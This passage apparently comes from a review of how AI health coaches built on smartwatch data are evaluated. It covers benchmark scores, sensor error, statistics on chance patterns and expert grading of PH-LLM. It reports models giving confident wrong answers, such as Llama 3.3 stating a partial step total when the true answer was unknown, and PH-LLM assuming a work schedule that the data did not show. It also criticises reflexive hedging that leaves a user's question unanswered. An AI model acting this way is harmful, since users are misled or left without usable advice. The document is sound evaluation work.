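| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96% | 65% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 82% | 43% | 42% |

Two of the newest models made almost no mistakes on the invented people. All 18 of Gemini 4 Neon's errors were unfinished answers, because it reached its limit of 4,000 output tokens (pieces of words) while working through the record. With a higher limit, it might have matched the others.

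Five of the 100 questions had no answer, such as a weekly step total with three days missing. These three models correctly replied "unknown" to all five, but Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.1 never did. Even when the product's summary stated that the total was unknown because the data covered only four of seven days, Llama 3.3 gave the partial sum of 29,680 steps as the answer.

The newest models are clearly better at this than Gemini 2.0 Flash was at planning to check for missing data. It is hard to tell how much better, because there were only five questions and the prompt told every model to answer "unknown" when the data couldn't support an answer. A user asking about last month's sleep wouldn't include that instruction.

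Real records may be harder for models than invented ones. The team put similar questions about 16 real Fitbit users to six freely available models. When the models had the full record and "unknown" was the only right answer, they gave it in 16 of 30 cases for an invented person, but in 12 of 48 for the real people. With the company's product, they gave it in only 3 of 48, partly because they tended to repeat whatever number the product's summary contained. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon didn't take this part of the test, so it doesn't show how well they handle gaps that weren't created deliberately.

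Another common error was to see a trend in random variation. Eight of the ten invented people had no real trend in heart rate variability, so the right answer for them was "flat". Given the raw record, the nine models together answered the trend question correctly 44% of the time. In one case, Llama 3.3 compared weekly averages and reported a decline. The company's software got these right because it reports a trend only if the slope of a fitted line is at least 2.5 times its standard error. That cautious rule suits a test in which most people have no trend, but it might miss a slow, real change in someone else. The strongest models mostly avoided the error, since Claude Fable 5.2 made only two mistakes in all 100 questions and GPT-6.2 Astra made four.

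The PHIA scores are much lower, partly because of problems with the answer key. Kodathala and colleagues recomputed the answers and found that the key's "last 7 days" covers eight days. The key also counts minutes in bed as minutes of sleep, and some of its answers about light sleep include all sleep. The team then tested its own software on a larger set of 1,837 questions, with people choosing the calculation for each one. The software matched 78.1% of the key's answers when it used the periods stated in the questions and 94.7% when it used the key's longer periods. It made no arithmetic errors in either case.

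This explains why the models score higher when the grader takes the periods as worded. The remaining errors are harder to interpret because the models had to do the sums without running code and some of the faulty answers affect both ways of scoring. In Lee and colleagues' test, working without code lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points. PHIA is therefore a poor guide to how often the newest models get a calculation wrong, but it shows that even a test with computed answers depends on definitions that someone chose. A user who asks how long they slept might also mean time in bed.

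Moving the calculation out of the model can also add errors. On the PHIA questions, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52% with the company's product, 15 points lower than with the raw record. The product released as little data as it could to protect privacy. For questions about how many days met a condition, the product calculated the number but showed the model only whether there were any such days. The team later corrected this.

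Computed tests could do more to check how models handle faulty records. In 2025, for example, Ken Gu, who also worked on the Google prototype, published *RADAR* with colleagues to test language models on imperfect tables. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar note that such research has found that missing data affect how well a system analyzes the remaining data. The planning rubric's item on missing data addresses the same weakness.

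### Predicting how someone feels

People often want a coach to tell them something their watch doesn't record, such as whether they are under too much stress. In *BALMS*, Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of inference against people's own reports. They gave five models one to two weeks of a person's phone or Fitbit data and had them predict that person's score for mood, stress or anxiety. They then measured how far the predictions were from the reported scores, on average.

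For comparison, they also computed the error of a method that ignores the sensors and always predicts the average score in the training data.

| | Mood | Stress | Anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicting the average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Best of 40 combinations of model and method | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Of the 120 results for the three scores, 12 beat the average. Nine of those were for mood and none were for anxiety. The best of 40 attempts will also look somewhat better than it is, because luck partly determines which one ranks first.

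The models may have missed information that was in the data, or the data may contain little information about how people feel on a given day. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The models were also modest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strongest, and the other four were open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. A more capable model might do better, but only if the sensors pick up the relevant information.

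Wu and colleagues also had the models explain their predictions. The open models often wrote fluent explanations without comparing one period with another or lining up events in time. So a coach could explain to a user that their poor sleep and raised heart rate point to high stress, yet be no more accurate than a guess made without the data. Checking the prediction against the user's own report would show the problem, but checking the arithmetic would not, because the sleep and heart rate figures could all be correct.

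### What a perfect score would leave out

Most published tests don't cover advice. In their November 2026 review of eight benchmarks, Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that 99.5% of the questions they sorted were data analysis. Most of these required the model to look up or summarize a single measure, such as yesterday's steps. Questions about advice based on someone's data made up no more than about 0.5%. The 0.2% of questions that concerned data quality were separate from the others, so a model might have to find the gaps in a record but never had to use what it found in a later calculation.

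These shares exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Software can turn one template into thousands of questions, which gives simple calculations a large weight. The count also leaves out a diabetes benchmark with 360,600 examples because its questions aren't public, and some of those questions call for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about high glucose. Templates also produce questions that no user would ask, such as PHIA's "How many days have I slept for 519 minutes or less today?"

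All of the benchmarks that other researchers can reuse on a new model were single-turn, meaning the model replies once and the test ends. At most, the prompt included an earlier conversation. Real requests are often vague, and a coach has to find out what the person means, but one of the eight benchmarks labeled questions that need clarification as "unanswerable". WearableQA, BALMS and the AskWearables study came out too late for the review or fell outside it, but they also lack a user who responds to the model.

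More questions about missing data would help, and they are easy to make. A researcher could take a complete month of sleep data, delete most of the weekends and ask the model for the monthly average with a range. The researcher would know the true average and could check whether the model detected that the missing days were mostly weekends and whether its range contained the true value.

Advice is harder to check this way, because the same correct number can lead to good or bad advice. Suppose the runner's watch had recorded all 30 nights and the average really was 6 hours 26 minutes. One coach replies that this is too little and recommends going to bed 45 minutes earlier. Another coach gives the same average and asks what keeps the runner up. The runner has a baby who wakes at two and five, so an earlier bedtime might help a little, but sharing the night feeds with a partner would help more.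 Both coaches would get full marks if the answer key contained only the average. To reward the second coach, the test's author would have to know about the baby, and someone would have to play the runner and answer the coach's question.

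## Sensor error and overconfident conclusions

An answer key computed from a watch's records includes any errors in those records. If the runner's watch had counted half an hour of lying awake as sleep every night, an answer of 6 hours 26 minutes would still have been marked correct. A coach needs to know how large such errors can be, because they limit what it can conclude about one person.

### How far off the devices are

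To measure a device's error, researchers have people wear it together with a reference instrument and subtract the reference reading from the device's. The average difference is the bias, the amount by which the device tends to read too high or too low. About 95% of the differences usually lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the bias.

Polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, is the reference method for measuring sleep. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) compared the six devices with polysomnography in 62 participants, some with suspected sleep apnea, who each spent one night in a laboratory at Antwerp University Hospital.

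VO2 max, a standard measure of fitness, is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, in milliliters per kilogram of body weight per minute. In *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) compared the watch's estimates with breath analysis during a treadmill test. The same team tested Google's watch, including its calorie counts, in *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026). In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025), 13 healthy adults slept at home wearing a chest strap that records the heart's electrical signal, for a total of 536 nights.

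| Metric | Device | Sample | Bias | Scatter around the bias (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep sleep | Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 people | −2 min | ±64 min |
| Deep sleep | WHOOP 4.0 | 40 people | +31 min | ±62 min |
| Deep sleep | Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 people | −25 min | ±61 min |
| VO2 max | Pixel Watch 3 | 26 people | −0.5 | ±12 |
| VO2 max | Apple Watch Series 10 | 35 people | −6.3 | ±12 |
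| Calories in the treadmill test | Pixel Watch 3 | 30 people | −8 kcal | ±64 kcal |
| Heart rate variability | Oura Ring 4 | 139 nights | about 1 ms | ±11 ms |
| Heart rate variability | WHOOP 4.0 | 289 nights | about 1 ms | ±12 ms |

The three devices in the deep sleep rows differ greatly in bias but hardly at all in scatter. Software can subtract a constant bias but not scatter. The scatter here is about as large as the deep sleep being measured, which averaged only 60 to 70 minutes. The two VO2 max rows show the same pattern. Apple's watch reads about 6 points too low and Google's is nearly right on average, but an individual estimate from either can easily be 10 points away from that device's average error.

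Even the bias may differ between people. Apple's watch underestimated fitness by 7.8 points for the 25 fittest participants and by 2.4 points for the other ten, although these groups are too small to confirm a difference. It placed half of all participants at least two bands from their true position on a fitness scale divided into ten-percentile bands. A coach that relies on the watch could therefore wrongly tell someone that their fitness is below average for their age. De Oliveira Gomes retells a journalist's similar experience in *Can AI Understand Your Health?*, a post on the company Thryve's blog. ChatGPT Health graded the journalist's cardiovascular fitness "F" from a decade of watch data, and the grade varied between F and D in later conversations.

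Because each person slept in the laboratory only once, the sleep results can't show whether a watch that misses 40 minutes of someone's deep sleep tonight will miss 40 minutes again tomorrow. This matters for coaching because the person's trend is still meaningful if the error stays the same. If the error changes every night, the trend is noisy, but averaging helps. Lambe and colleagues raise the same question about Apple's VO2 max estimates and knew of no independent study of whether they are consistent over time.

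Sleep trackers are better at telling sleep from wakefulness than at telling the stages of sleep apart, but they systematically mistake wakefulness for sleep. The six devices recognized more than 90% of the time people were asleep but only 29% to 52% of the time they were awake, so someone who lies still and worries for an hour may have much of that hour recorded as sleep. Agreement with the laboratory on sleep stages ranged from a kappa of 0.21 for the Garmin Vivosmart 4 to 0.53 for the Apple Watch, but this ranking isn't firm. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* summarizes a 2023 study of 75 people in which the same Apple model was in the weaker group, behind watches from Google, Samsung and Fitbit.

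Sleep-tracking software is improving. *Performance analysis of updated Sleep Tracking algorithms* (Charton, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's own tests on 50 nights, in which a new algorithm raised kappa from 0.56 to 0.63 and accuracy from 71% to 77%. At 77% accuracy, the algorithm still mislabels about 110 minutes of an eight-hour night.

Calorie counts are among the least reliable metrics. A watch infers energy use from movement, heart rate and facts such as weight, because it doesn't measure breath. The Pixel Watch's average error was 15%, but individual errors ranged from 2% to 49%. *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* tested watches from four companies during cycling and found larger errors in people with more body fat. Such an error could persist for months in the same person, and averaging wouldn't reduce it. Someone who eats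 enough to replace the calories their watch counted could gain weight while following the advice exactly.

Wearables measure heart rate variability much more accurately. The average error was 6% for the newest Oura ring and 8% for WHOOP, though it reached 16% for a Polar watch. The runner's reading of 38 milliseconds was 14 below the two-month average of 52, a bigger difference than the scatter in the table. A constant bias would shift both numbers equally, so it wouldn't affect the difference. The coach can therefore conclude with fair confidence that the runner's heart rate variability was low last night, but the cause is still unknown.

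### When the device or its software changes

Comparing people's readings with their own past readings removes sensor bias only while that bias stays constant. According to the table, someone who replaces an Apple Watch Series 8 with a WHOOP 4.0 would gain nearly an hour of recorded deep sleep a night without sleeping any differently.

Brands also define heart rate variability differently. Polar's watch averages it over the first four hours of sleep, while WHOOP gives extra weight to the last period of deep sleep. WHOOP keeps its formula secret, so Dial and colleagues compared its number with the average for the whole night. Two WHOOP employees objected in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* (Grosicki and Presby, 2025), arguing for comparing measurements defined the same way. Some of the error in the WHOOP row may come from the difference in definition, but a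 user who changes brands will see a jump in their readings either way.

A software update can have the same effect on a watch that the person has worn for years. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, compared Canadian users' activity in the seven days before and after they updated the watch's operating system. After the update from version 7 to version 8, recorded exercise rose by 13%, or about five and a half minutes a day. Recorded exercise hadn't changed between the two weeks before the update, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The next year's update lowered it by 9%. Buying a new watch made no clear difference, but the researchers had to pool switches between many models to test this.

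In August 2025, Fitbit told users in its forum that new tracking technology had changed the sleep stages, sleep time and time awake it reported. One person replied that they used a Fitbit to follow the sleep of a sister with Alzheimer's disease. It had begun to show her awake for a couple of hours at night, and they had thought her mental health was declining until they read the notice. They still weren't sure what to think, because their own tracker, the same model, seemed unaffected. A language model given the sister's record without the notice could easily make the same mistake, and would probably present the wrong conclusion in fluent prose.

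Companies don't always announce such changes, according to *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior*. But Sturrock and colleagues could date each update because Apple's health database stores the software version with every heart rate measurement. A coach with access to that field could check for an update before it comments on a sudden change.

### What two weeks of sleep can show

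Suppose the runner's watch recorded an average of 62 minutes of deep sleep a night last week and 50 this week. The nightly readings normally have a standard deviation of 25 minutes, which includes real variation and random sensor error.

A seven-night average varies less than a single night, with a standard error of 25/√7, or about 9.4 minutes. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(9.4² + 9.4²), or about 13.4 minutes, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 26 minutes. So if the runner's sleep had not changed, 95% of weekly differences would fall between −26 and +26 minutes. More than a third would be at least as large as the 12 minutes the runner is asking about.

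A 12-minute difference would reach the edge of that range only with about 34 nights in each period. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, the runner would need about 68 nights in each. These numbers assume that nights are independent, but a stressful week affects several nights in a row, which widens the true margin. Missing nights of data also widen it.

*Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) cites research in which single-day measurements varied by 20% to 30%, and treats 14 days as enough for a stable baseline. That may be enough for some purposes, but a 14-night average of the runner's deep sleep would have a margin of error of ±13 minutes, as large as the change in question.

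Averaging over more nights reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't rule out other explanations for a change. In a Fitbit forum post titled *lower average DEEP SLEEP; algorithm change?*, a user who logs every night in a spreadsheet reported an average of 79 minutes for the last four months of 2025 and 65 minutes for the first three months of 2026. If this person's deep sleep also varies by 25 minutes a night, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 7 minutes, so the 14-minute drop is probably not due to chance. It could come from a Fitbit update, the season or a real change in the person's sleep, and the spreadsheet alone isn't enough to determine which.

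### Chance patterns among twenty metrics

A coach can also look for links between metrics, such as deeper sleep after days with more steps. With 20 metrics, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A link passes the usual statistical test if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If all 20 metrics were unrelated, about 9 or 10 of the 190 pairs would still pass.

In a month of daily data, a correlation of 0.36 is enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A coach that searched the month would therefore almost always find something to report, and the graph would look convincing. Checking whether each of 20 metrics predicts the others the next day adds 380 tests and about 19 more chance findings.

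Overlap between real metrics makes the problem worse. The 20 metrics that PH-LLM's developers used for sleep prediction include both sleep duration and time spent asleep. Such pairs correlate for everyone, so they give the user no useful information. A list of "your personal patterns" would mix them with accidental correlations and perhaps one or two that are real and useful.

One remedy is to make the test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 190. A correlation in a month of data would then have to reach about 0.62 to pass, and most real links between behavior and sleep are probably weaker than that. It is often better for the coach to note the patterns it finds this month and test only those on next month's data. A chance pattern has about a 1 in 40 probability of passing again in the same direction, so the 9 or 10 false patterns per user would fall to about one for every four users.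 Lee and colleagues screened their test questions in a similar way.

Even a pattern that holds up doesn't show what causes what. Long walks may improve the runner's sleep, or the runner may take them on days off and sleep better because there was no work. If the walks matter enough, the runner could test this by tossing a coin each afternoon for a few weeks to decide whether to go.

### Predicting how someone slept

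Many statements in wearable coaching are about how the user feels, for example "You may be feeling tired today." Cosentino and colleagues tested how well sensor data support such statements. The data came from a study in which people wore a tracker for four weeks and answered 16 survey questions about their sleep and its effects, such as restlessness or trouble concentrating. For each question, the models had to predict whether a person had given the most extreme answer. They used the average and the variability of the 20 measurements over 15 days. (The paper gives the number of people as 4,759 in one place and 7,114 in another.)

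The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reported very restless sleep than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Models built for this task reached only about 0.55 to 0.75. PH-LLM did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted measurements to estimate a probability. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant.

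PH-LLM needed an adapter to reach that level, a small additional network trained on about 5,000 examples to convert the measurements into a form the model could use. When it received the same measurements only as text, without examples, its AUROC was lower on all 16 questions, by between 0.05 and 0.31. On daytime sleepiness the gap was 0.30, and the text-only version did no better than chance. Coaches that work from a written summary of the user's data may have the same problem, although newer models may extract more from the same text.

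An AUROC of 0.75 is too low to justify telling a particular person how they slept. Suppose 10% of users would report very restless sleep, and a coach tells the 10% with the highest scores that they slept very restlessly. If the scores of users who would report it and those who wouldn't follow bell curves of equal width, the coach would be right about 32% of the time at an AUROC of 0.75 and 13% at 0.55, compared with 10% if it picked users at random.

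Some of this weakness comes from the design. The models compared different people, who may mean different things by "restless", and had to separate the most extreme answer from all the others. A coach with several months of one person's ratings might predict that person's next rating better. But Wu and colleagues had similar trouble with mood, stress and anxiety, so the difficulty isn't limited to sleep surveys.

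Larger models trained directly on sensor data do better on some health questions. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, trained one on more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. On 34 of 35 prediction tasks, it beat conventional models that used hand-designed sensor features, but it beat predictions from demographic information alone on only 24 of 30, partly because some of the predicted risk scores are calculated from demographic facts.

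The team then had clinicians rate health summaries for 31 people. The clinicians did not rate summaries based on the model's predictions significantly worse than those based on the true measurements. The predictions may have been good enough for this purpose. Or clinicians may be unable to tell from a plausible summary whether the facts behind it are right, in which case high ratings wouldn't reveal sensor error.

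Asking people how they feel is usually more reliable than inferring it from sensor data. Daniel Barone, a sleep physician at Weill Cornell Medicine quoted in *Are Sleep Trackers Making Us Ontologically Insecure*, would advise a patient who wakes up feeling fine, but whose ring reports no deep sleep, to throw the ring away. A coach doesn't have to go that far, but it can ask "How did you sleep?" before interpreting the night's data, and give the answer more weight than the reported sleep stages.

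### Overconfident, calibrated and evasive replies

Suppose the runner asks about the 12 minutes of lost deep sleep. An overconfident coach might reply, "Your deep sleep fell this week because your training load is too high. Cut your mileage by 20%." The coach would be treating an ordinary fluctuation as a real change, then picking one cause and prescribing a remedy.

A better reply would be, "Your watch recorded 12 minutes less deep sleep a night than last week. Your average often moves that much, so I wouldn't change your training because of it. Have you felt more tired than usual?" This reply is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches the evidence. If a calibrated coach makes many claims with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should turn out to be true.

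The usual objection, that a coach that keeps mentioning uncertainty is useless, is largely right. "Wearable data can be inaccurate and many factors affect sleep, so consider speaking to a professional" is always true of every user, and it leaves the runner's question unanswered. Users also can't tell which replies to doubt if every reply carries a warning. And caution about one risk can hide a failure to catch another. Experts interviewed by Cosentino and colleagues described the model as cautious and more sensitive to overtraining, but they were concerned that it sometimes failed to identify too little sleep as a possible cause of harm.

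The calibrated reply avoids this by clearly recommending no change to the training. Advice can be clear even when the cause is uncertain. For example, suppose that on the morning of the low heart rate variability, training hard while ill would be 20 times as bad for the runner as postponing the session unnecessarily. Postponing is then the better choice whenever the probability of illness is above 1 in 20. A coach could say, "You're probably not ill, but if your throat is sore, move the intervals to tomorrow."

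Developers can help a model account for sensor error by supplying uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* describes a system that pairs such estimates with a language-model coach. The estimates don't guarantee that the model's wording will reflect the uncertainty. The AskWearables study partly covers this with questions about missing days. Expressing doubt about a complete but noisy record is a different skill, because nothing in the table looks wrong.

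A researcher could test this by simulating a year of nights for a person whose true average deep sleep never changes, with the same 25-minute variation as before, and having the coach comment every week. A coach that reported a change whenever two weekly averages differed by 10 minutes or more would raise a false alarm in about 45% of weeks. A coach that always hedged would raise none, so the test also needs people whose deep sleep really falls, say by 40 minutes. The coach that always hedged would miss that drop, while one that used the 26-minute margin would notice it about 85% of the time in the first full week.

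## Case studies graded by experts

Simulated nights can show how often a coach raises a false alarm, but judging a full page of interpretation and advice still takes an expert. Cosentino and colleagues had experts do this for PH-LLM, the model that outscored human experts on the practice exams. Because both tests used the same model, the results can show whether its lead on the exams extends to the quality of its advice.

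### What went into a case study

The team built 857 case studies, 507 about sleep and 350 about fitness. Each one combined up to a month of watch data from a real, anonymous user with a written interpretation and advice. The team used 757 of them to develop PH-LLM and held back 100, 50 from each field, for the final grading.

Six sleep specialists and seven athletic trainers wrote the expert texts. They rewrote Gemini drafts as needed for the training cases, but wrote the texts for the 100 held-out cases from scratch so that raters could compare a person's work with a model's.

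| | Sleep | Fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch data | Up to 29 days of bedtimes, wake times, sleep stages, sleep efficiency and naps | 30 days of training load, workouts, sleep, resting heart rate and heart rate variability |
| About the person | Age and gender | Age, gender, height and weight, plus an invented report of soreness and readiness |
| Sections to write | Insights, possible causes, recommendations | Demographics, training load, sleep, health metrics, and an assessment with a readiness score from 1 to 5 |

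Software had done much of the analysis before anyone started writing. The sleep data included averages, ranges and percentiles for users of the same age and gender. The fitness data included a workload ratio, which is the training load of the past seven days divided by the average weekly load over four weeks. The models' prompts summarized the guidelines written for the experts. One prompt listed a workload ratio above 1.5 as a possible sign of higher injury risk, and another recommended a low readiness score after a sharp drop in recent sleep. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Xu and Heydari's team criticized earlier systems of this kind for covering narrow fitness or sleep questions without deep numerical analysis.

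### What the raters scored

For each held-out case, an expert rated three answers, written by Gemini Ultra 1.0 (the base model), PH-LLM and another expert. No expert rated a case they had answered themselves. The rubric had 15 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Twelve applied to every section and three to the case as a whole.

| Rubric items | What earns a 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Important user data, interpretations and domain knowledge (3 items) | All of it is present |
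| Unimportant user data, interpretations and domain knowledge (3 items) | None |
| Errors in user data, in domain knowledge, and in important and unimportant interpretations (4 items) | None |
| Assumptions about the user; invented knowledge (2 items) | None |
| Whole case: potential for harm, readability, overall quality (3 items) | No harm, easy to read, no changes needed |

Nine of the twelve section items give full marks for the absence of a fault. If experts applied the items literally, a nearly empty section would earn a 5 on those nine and a 1 on the other three, for an average of 4.0. No expert would grade that way, but the arithmetic shows how little of the scale is left to distinguish between useful answers. In a published example, PH-LLM's entire comment on outside influences on a man's sleep was "There is insufficient documentation to comment on this." The comment is honest, and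 it can hardly lose marks for errors or assumptions.

Potential harm also has very little effect on the average. Each sleep answer received 39 ratings, twelve for each of its three sections and three for the whole case, and only one concerned harm. If PH-LLM had given one user advice likely to cause serious harm, and the harm rating had dropped from 5 to 1, its overall sleep average would have fallen by less than 0.002. *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of fitness coaching, applies a separate penalty for unsafe recommendations.

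No rubric item covers overconfidence. The closest one covers errors in important interpretations and also gives credit for declining to answer when data are missing. Like the computed tests, the rubric can't detect sensor errors.

### The ratings beside the exam scores

| | PH-LLM | Base model | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sleep exam | 79% | 77% | 76% |
| Sleep cases, average rating | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.75 |
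| Fitness exam | 88% | 88% | 71% |
| Fitness cases | No significant difference from experts | No significant difference from experts | – |

PH-LLM scored slightly higher than experts on the sleep exam but lower on the sleep case studies. In fitness, it led by 17 points on the exam but had no lead in the case studies, and it scored significantly lower than the experts on one section, training load.

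The training load result may be a side effect of fine-tuning, because PH-LLM also did worse than the base model on that measure. Cosentino and colleagues suspect that the problem came from the cases used for fine-tuning, which began as drafts written by a model. Raters' comments suggested that some wrong statements about rest periods had survived the editing, and PH-LLM may have learned them.

Fine-tuning helped more on the sleep case studies, where it closed about two-fifths of the gap between the base model and the experts. Ratings improved for the insights and possible causes, but did not improve significantly for the recommendations, the section a user would act on.

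The sleep results show that a model can score higher than experts on an exam without giving better advice. One can't subtract a rating from an exam score, though, and two fields are too few to estimate how closely exam scores and advice quality are related. The results also don't show that the advice was bad, since raters gave PH-LLM's sleep answers the top mark 73% of the time.

The fitness result is harder to interpret. PH-LLM's extra knowledge may have been irrelevant to the advice, since being able to answer questions about the muscle actions in a push-up probably doesn't help with it. Or one side may have given better advice, but the ratings were too coarse to detect the difference.

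MoveBench, published in October 2026, allows a broader comparison because it combines multiple-choice questions with open coaching tasks. Li and colleagues tested 15 models and report a "gap between knowing and doing", with large differences between models in safety awareness, program design and personalization. However, Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions and language models scored the open answers, so this evidence also has weaknesses.

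PH-LLM's shortfall against experts on sleep advice is easy to miss in the published version of the study. The 2024 abstract included the statement that "experts remain superior for sleep". The *Nature Medicine* abstract by Belyaeva and colleagues gives the exam scores next to the experts' scores, but for sleep advice it compares PH-LLM only with the base model. It also describes an evaluation "involving 857 real-world case studies", although the final grading covered 100.

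### When nearly everything gets a 5

Cosentino and colleagues say their study was limited by the high ratings, which made it hard to tell the models from the experts. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same problem two years later in *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*. They trained a very small model to write sleep guidance. Five medical students rated its guidance on a similar five-point rubric, and the average safety score was 4.99.

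The students gave the same score 72.9% of the time, but chance alone would produce about that much agreement if 85% of the scores were fives. Gwet's AC2 and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement beyond chance, but for these ratings AC2 was 0.92 and alpha was 0.235. They differ because they estimate chance agreement differently, which matters most when nearly all scores are the same.

The students also hadn't seen the watch data, so they couldn't tell whether the guidance described the right person. Tan and colleagues then ran a second round in which physicians and medical students could see the data. This round compared the small model with GPT Health, a commercial model, on 30 cases.

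| | Small model | GPT Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Accuracy about the person's data | 4.98 | 4.08 |
| Overall quality | 4.47 | 3.80 |

Safety scores were still at the top of the scale, but accuracy scores differed by almost a full point. The team was testing its own model, which it had trained on guidance in exactly this format. A narrow question that raters can check against the record seems to distinguish systems better than a general one about safety. PH-LLM's rubric also had narrow questions, but its headline averages combine them with many others that nearly every answer passes.

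Experts don't always give models' advice high marks. In *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education* (2025), experienced raters scored sleep advice from GPT-4o and Gemini. The best result, from GPT-4o with a detailed prompt, had eight ratings above neutral, three at neutral and two below. One criterion was whether the advice considered family commitments, which it largely did not. PH-LLM's rubric had no such criterion, and its case studies included no information about family.

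### How many independent judgments there were

The comparison between PH-LLM and the experts on sleep cases rests on about 2,600 ratings of each, and the reported *p*-value is 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But each grading of an answer produced 39 ratings, so the 2,600 ratings come from only about 67 gradings of 50 cases. Ratings of the same answer tend to rise and fall together, because a confused report loses marks on several items at once.

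A standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of ratings per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The study doesn't report *ρ*. If *ρ* were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 38 × 0.1 = 4.8, and the 2,600 ratings would carry about as much information as 540 independent ones.

| | As reported | If *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
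| Experts better than PH-LLM | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| PH-LLM better than the base model | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The experts' lead on the sleep cases is therefore probably real, but the benefit of fine-tuning is less certain. The correction is rough. It leaves out the fact that the same person rated all three answers to a case, which works in the study's favor by canceling out some of the difference between strict and generous raters.

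By the same reasoning, "no significant difference" in fitness does not rule out a real gap. With *ρ* at 0.1 and scores spread about as widely as in sleep, a gap of almost a tenth of a point could have gone undetected, which is roughly how much fine-tuning improved scores in sleep.

Rating all three answers together also made it easier to guess who had written each one. The experts addressed the user as "you". The models were prompted to do the same, but the insights section of PH-LLM's published sleep example uses "the user" throughout. Most raters would also have recognized Gemini's writing style, because the same group of experts had edited hundreds of its drafts. Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, since a rater might favor a colleague or be more lenient with a machine.

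The raters also worked quickly. On the sleep cases, the main group took an average of 27 minutes per case to read three answers and give 117 ratings, or about 14 seconds per rating, including reading. That is enough time to notice that something important is missing, but not to check every figure in the three answers against a table of 29 nights. Experts who had less time for the project and took on fewer cases needed 46 minutes for each.

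### What the experts couldn't tell from the data

Cosentino and colleagues published PH-LLM's complete answer to one sleep case, about a man in his early twenties. His bedtimes ranged from 4:10 p.m. to 6:22 a.m. He slept 6 hours 9 minutes on average and had taken four naps of about two hours each.

In one case study, PH-LLM advised a man to sleep from 11:30 p.m. to 7:15 a.m., saying this would be "helpful for your current work schedule". The data included nothing about his work. His bedtimes were consistent with rotating shifts, and if he worked them, he couldn't follow the advice. The team gives almost the same example in describing its interviews with the experts, noting that it would be unreasonable to recommend a very regular bedtime to a shift worker.

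PH-LLM's response also has smaller faults. It described his sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, as 86% and "slightly below the recommended range of 85-90%", although 86% is within that range. It also gave opposite explanations for his naps, first as a possible sign that he needed more sleep and, in the next section, as a possible sign of too little sleep drive, the pressure to sleep that builds up during the day.

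The experts had trouble with the same distinction. In half-hour interviews, a sleep specialist explained that someone who naps may lack the drive to fall asleep at night, while someone who sleeps too little may nap because the drive is so strong. The specialist found it hard to tell these cases apart from the data. One of the fitness experts said that 6 or 12 months of data would have given more context than 30 days.

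All of the experts found the recommendations the hardest part to write, because they didn't know what would be realistic for the person. They were also hard to judge. One specialist had advised some people to spend less time in bed, a common technique for treating insomnia, and expected that another expert would disagree with whatever they wrote. If so, some of the variation in the ratings reflects legitimate differences between schools of practice. Such disagreement among the experts the model learned from might also help explain why fine-tuning didn't noticeably improve its recommendations.

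Several experts noticed contradictions between sections. One described getting excited about a good section, then finding that the next one contradicted it. Such contradictions are likely because the models wrote each section in response to a separate prompt. The rubric was not good at catching them because raters scored most items one section at a time. A contradiction could lower the rating for overall quality, but that was only one of the 39 ratings for a sleep answer.

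The experts also worried that the model missed signs of detraining, the loss of fitness after someone cuts back on exercise. A fitness expert said that it was worse at pointing this out, and in a few cases the answers missed a rising resting heart rate. Overtraining can also raise resting heart rate, but it calls for rest, while someone who is detraining needs more exercise. Advice to rest, given as a precaution against overtraining, could therefore seem safe but make a detrained person's problem worse.

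Newer models quote a person's data more reliably than older ones did, but they can still misjudge the cause of a problem. Tan and colleagues found that 99% of the figures GPT-5.6 Sol quoted were in the person's record. Yet it advised a 69-year-old woman to allow more time for sleep when she was already in bed for about 70 minutes longer than she slept. Her problem was lying awake during the night, which more time in bed would not have addressed.

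### No user to answer questions

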